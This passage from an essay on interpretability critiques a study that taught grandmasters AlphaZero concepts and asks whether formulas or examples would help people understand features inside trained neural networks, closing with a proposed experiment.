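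This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, with four puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two sets at random, but with so few, one set could easily have been harder. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Whole-number changes that average 0.85, with eight gains, three ties and two losses, have a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

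The experiment also lacked the control that the researchers used for the earlier version of AlphaZero, because no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in random positions and then attempted the same new puzzles. Studying any of AlphaZero's surprising moves might teach a player to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that world champions already look for such moves and would be less easily influenced than weaker players. They call the result a proof of concept.

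Even if the lessons worked, it's unclear how well the grandmasters could describe the concepts afterwards. They called the ideas clever, complicated and "not natural". The researchers offer tentative descriptions, such as using an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive aims, but admit it is not obvious what the examples have in common. A person who learns this way may be able to predict AlphaZero's move in a new position without being able to state a rule that someone else could check.

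### What carries over to network features

None of these experiments gave people a formula for a feature inside a trained network and tested what they could do with it. Interpretability researchers would probably do better than most of the participants, who had little or no relevant training and learned each task in a single session. Researchers can also usually run a model on inputs they choose, which the participants could not do, and one well-chosen run may settle a question that is hard to answer by reading.

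Other differences suggest that features would be harder. Everyone knows what a bathroom is and why it might add to a price, but a coefficient for cos(2π*a*/5) means little to most people. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a number in GPT-J describes only one feature, yet it has nine terms, one more than the price formula that people found hard to use. However, those terms may be much easier to think of as circles than as coefficients. The capture-the-flag experiment does not settle whether a different presentation would help, because its English rules were literal translations of the formulas, and a summary of what a formula achieves might have helped more.

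The finding about unusual apartments probably carries over best to neural networks, since it concerns attention more than prices. People can become so absorbed in a formula that they stop examining the case it describes. Something similar may happen to researchers, who often study a network on ordinary inputs that their description already fits and may never try a string like @@. Telling people which inputs were odd worked for apartments, but a network's auditor may have no one who can do that.

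Teaching by example could also work for features without names, but only with carefully chosen examples. For instance, one of the leave-one-out maxima from the 432-parameter network ignores the third number from last. It equals the ordinary maximum in nine out of ten random lists of ten numbers, so a person who learned from random examples would probably conclude that the feature was "the largest number". Someone who read the one-line formula would not make this mistake. Schut and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing positions where their concepts made a difference, but they needed the vectors to do so.

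This feature would suit a direct test. One group of people could receive the formula, another examples, and a third both. A control group would study examples from an unrelated feature, to account for the effect of practice. Everyone would then predict the feature's value for new lists, including some where the third number from the end is the largest, and judge claims about how the network would respond to changes. Half of the claims should be false, so that agreeing with all of them would score no better than guessing. If people with the formula calculated the values correctly but judged the claims no better than the control group, the formula would have shown them how to calculate the feature without helping them understand how the network responds to changes.
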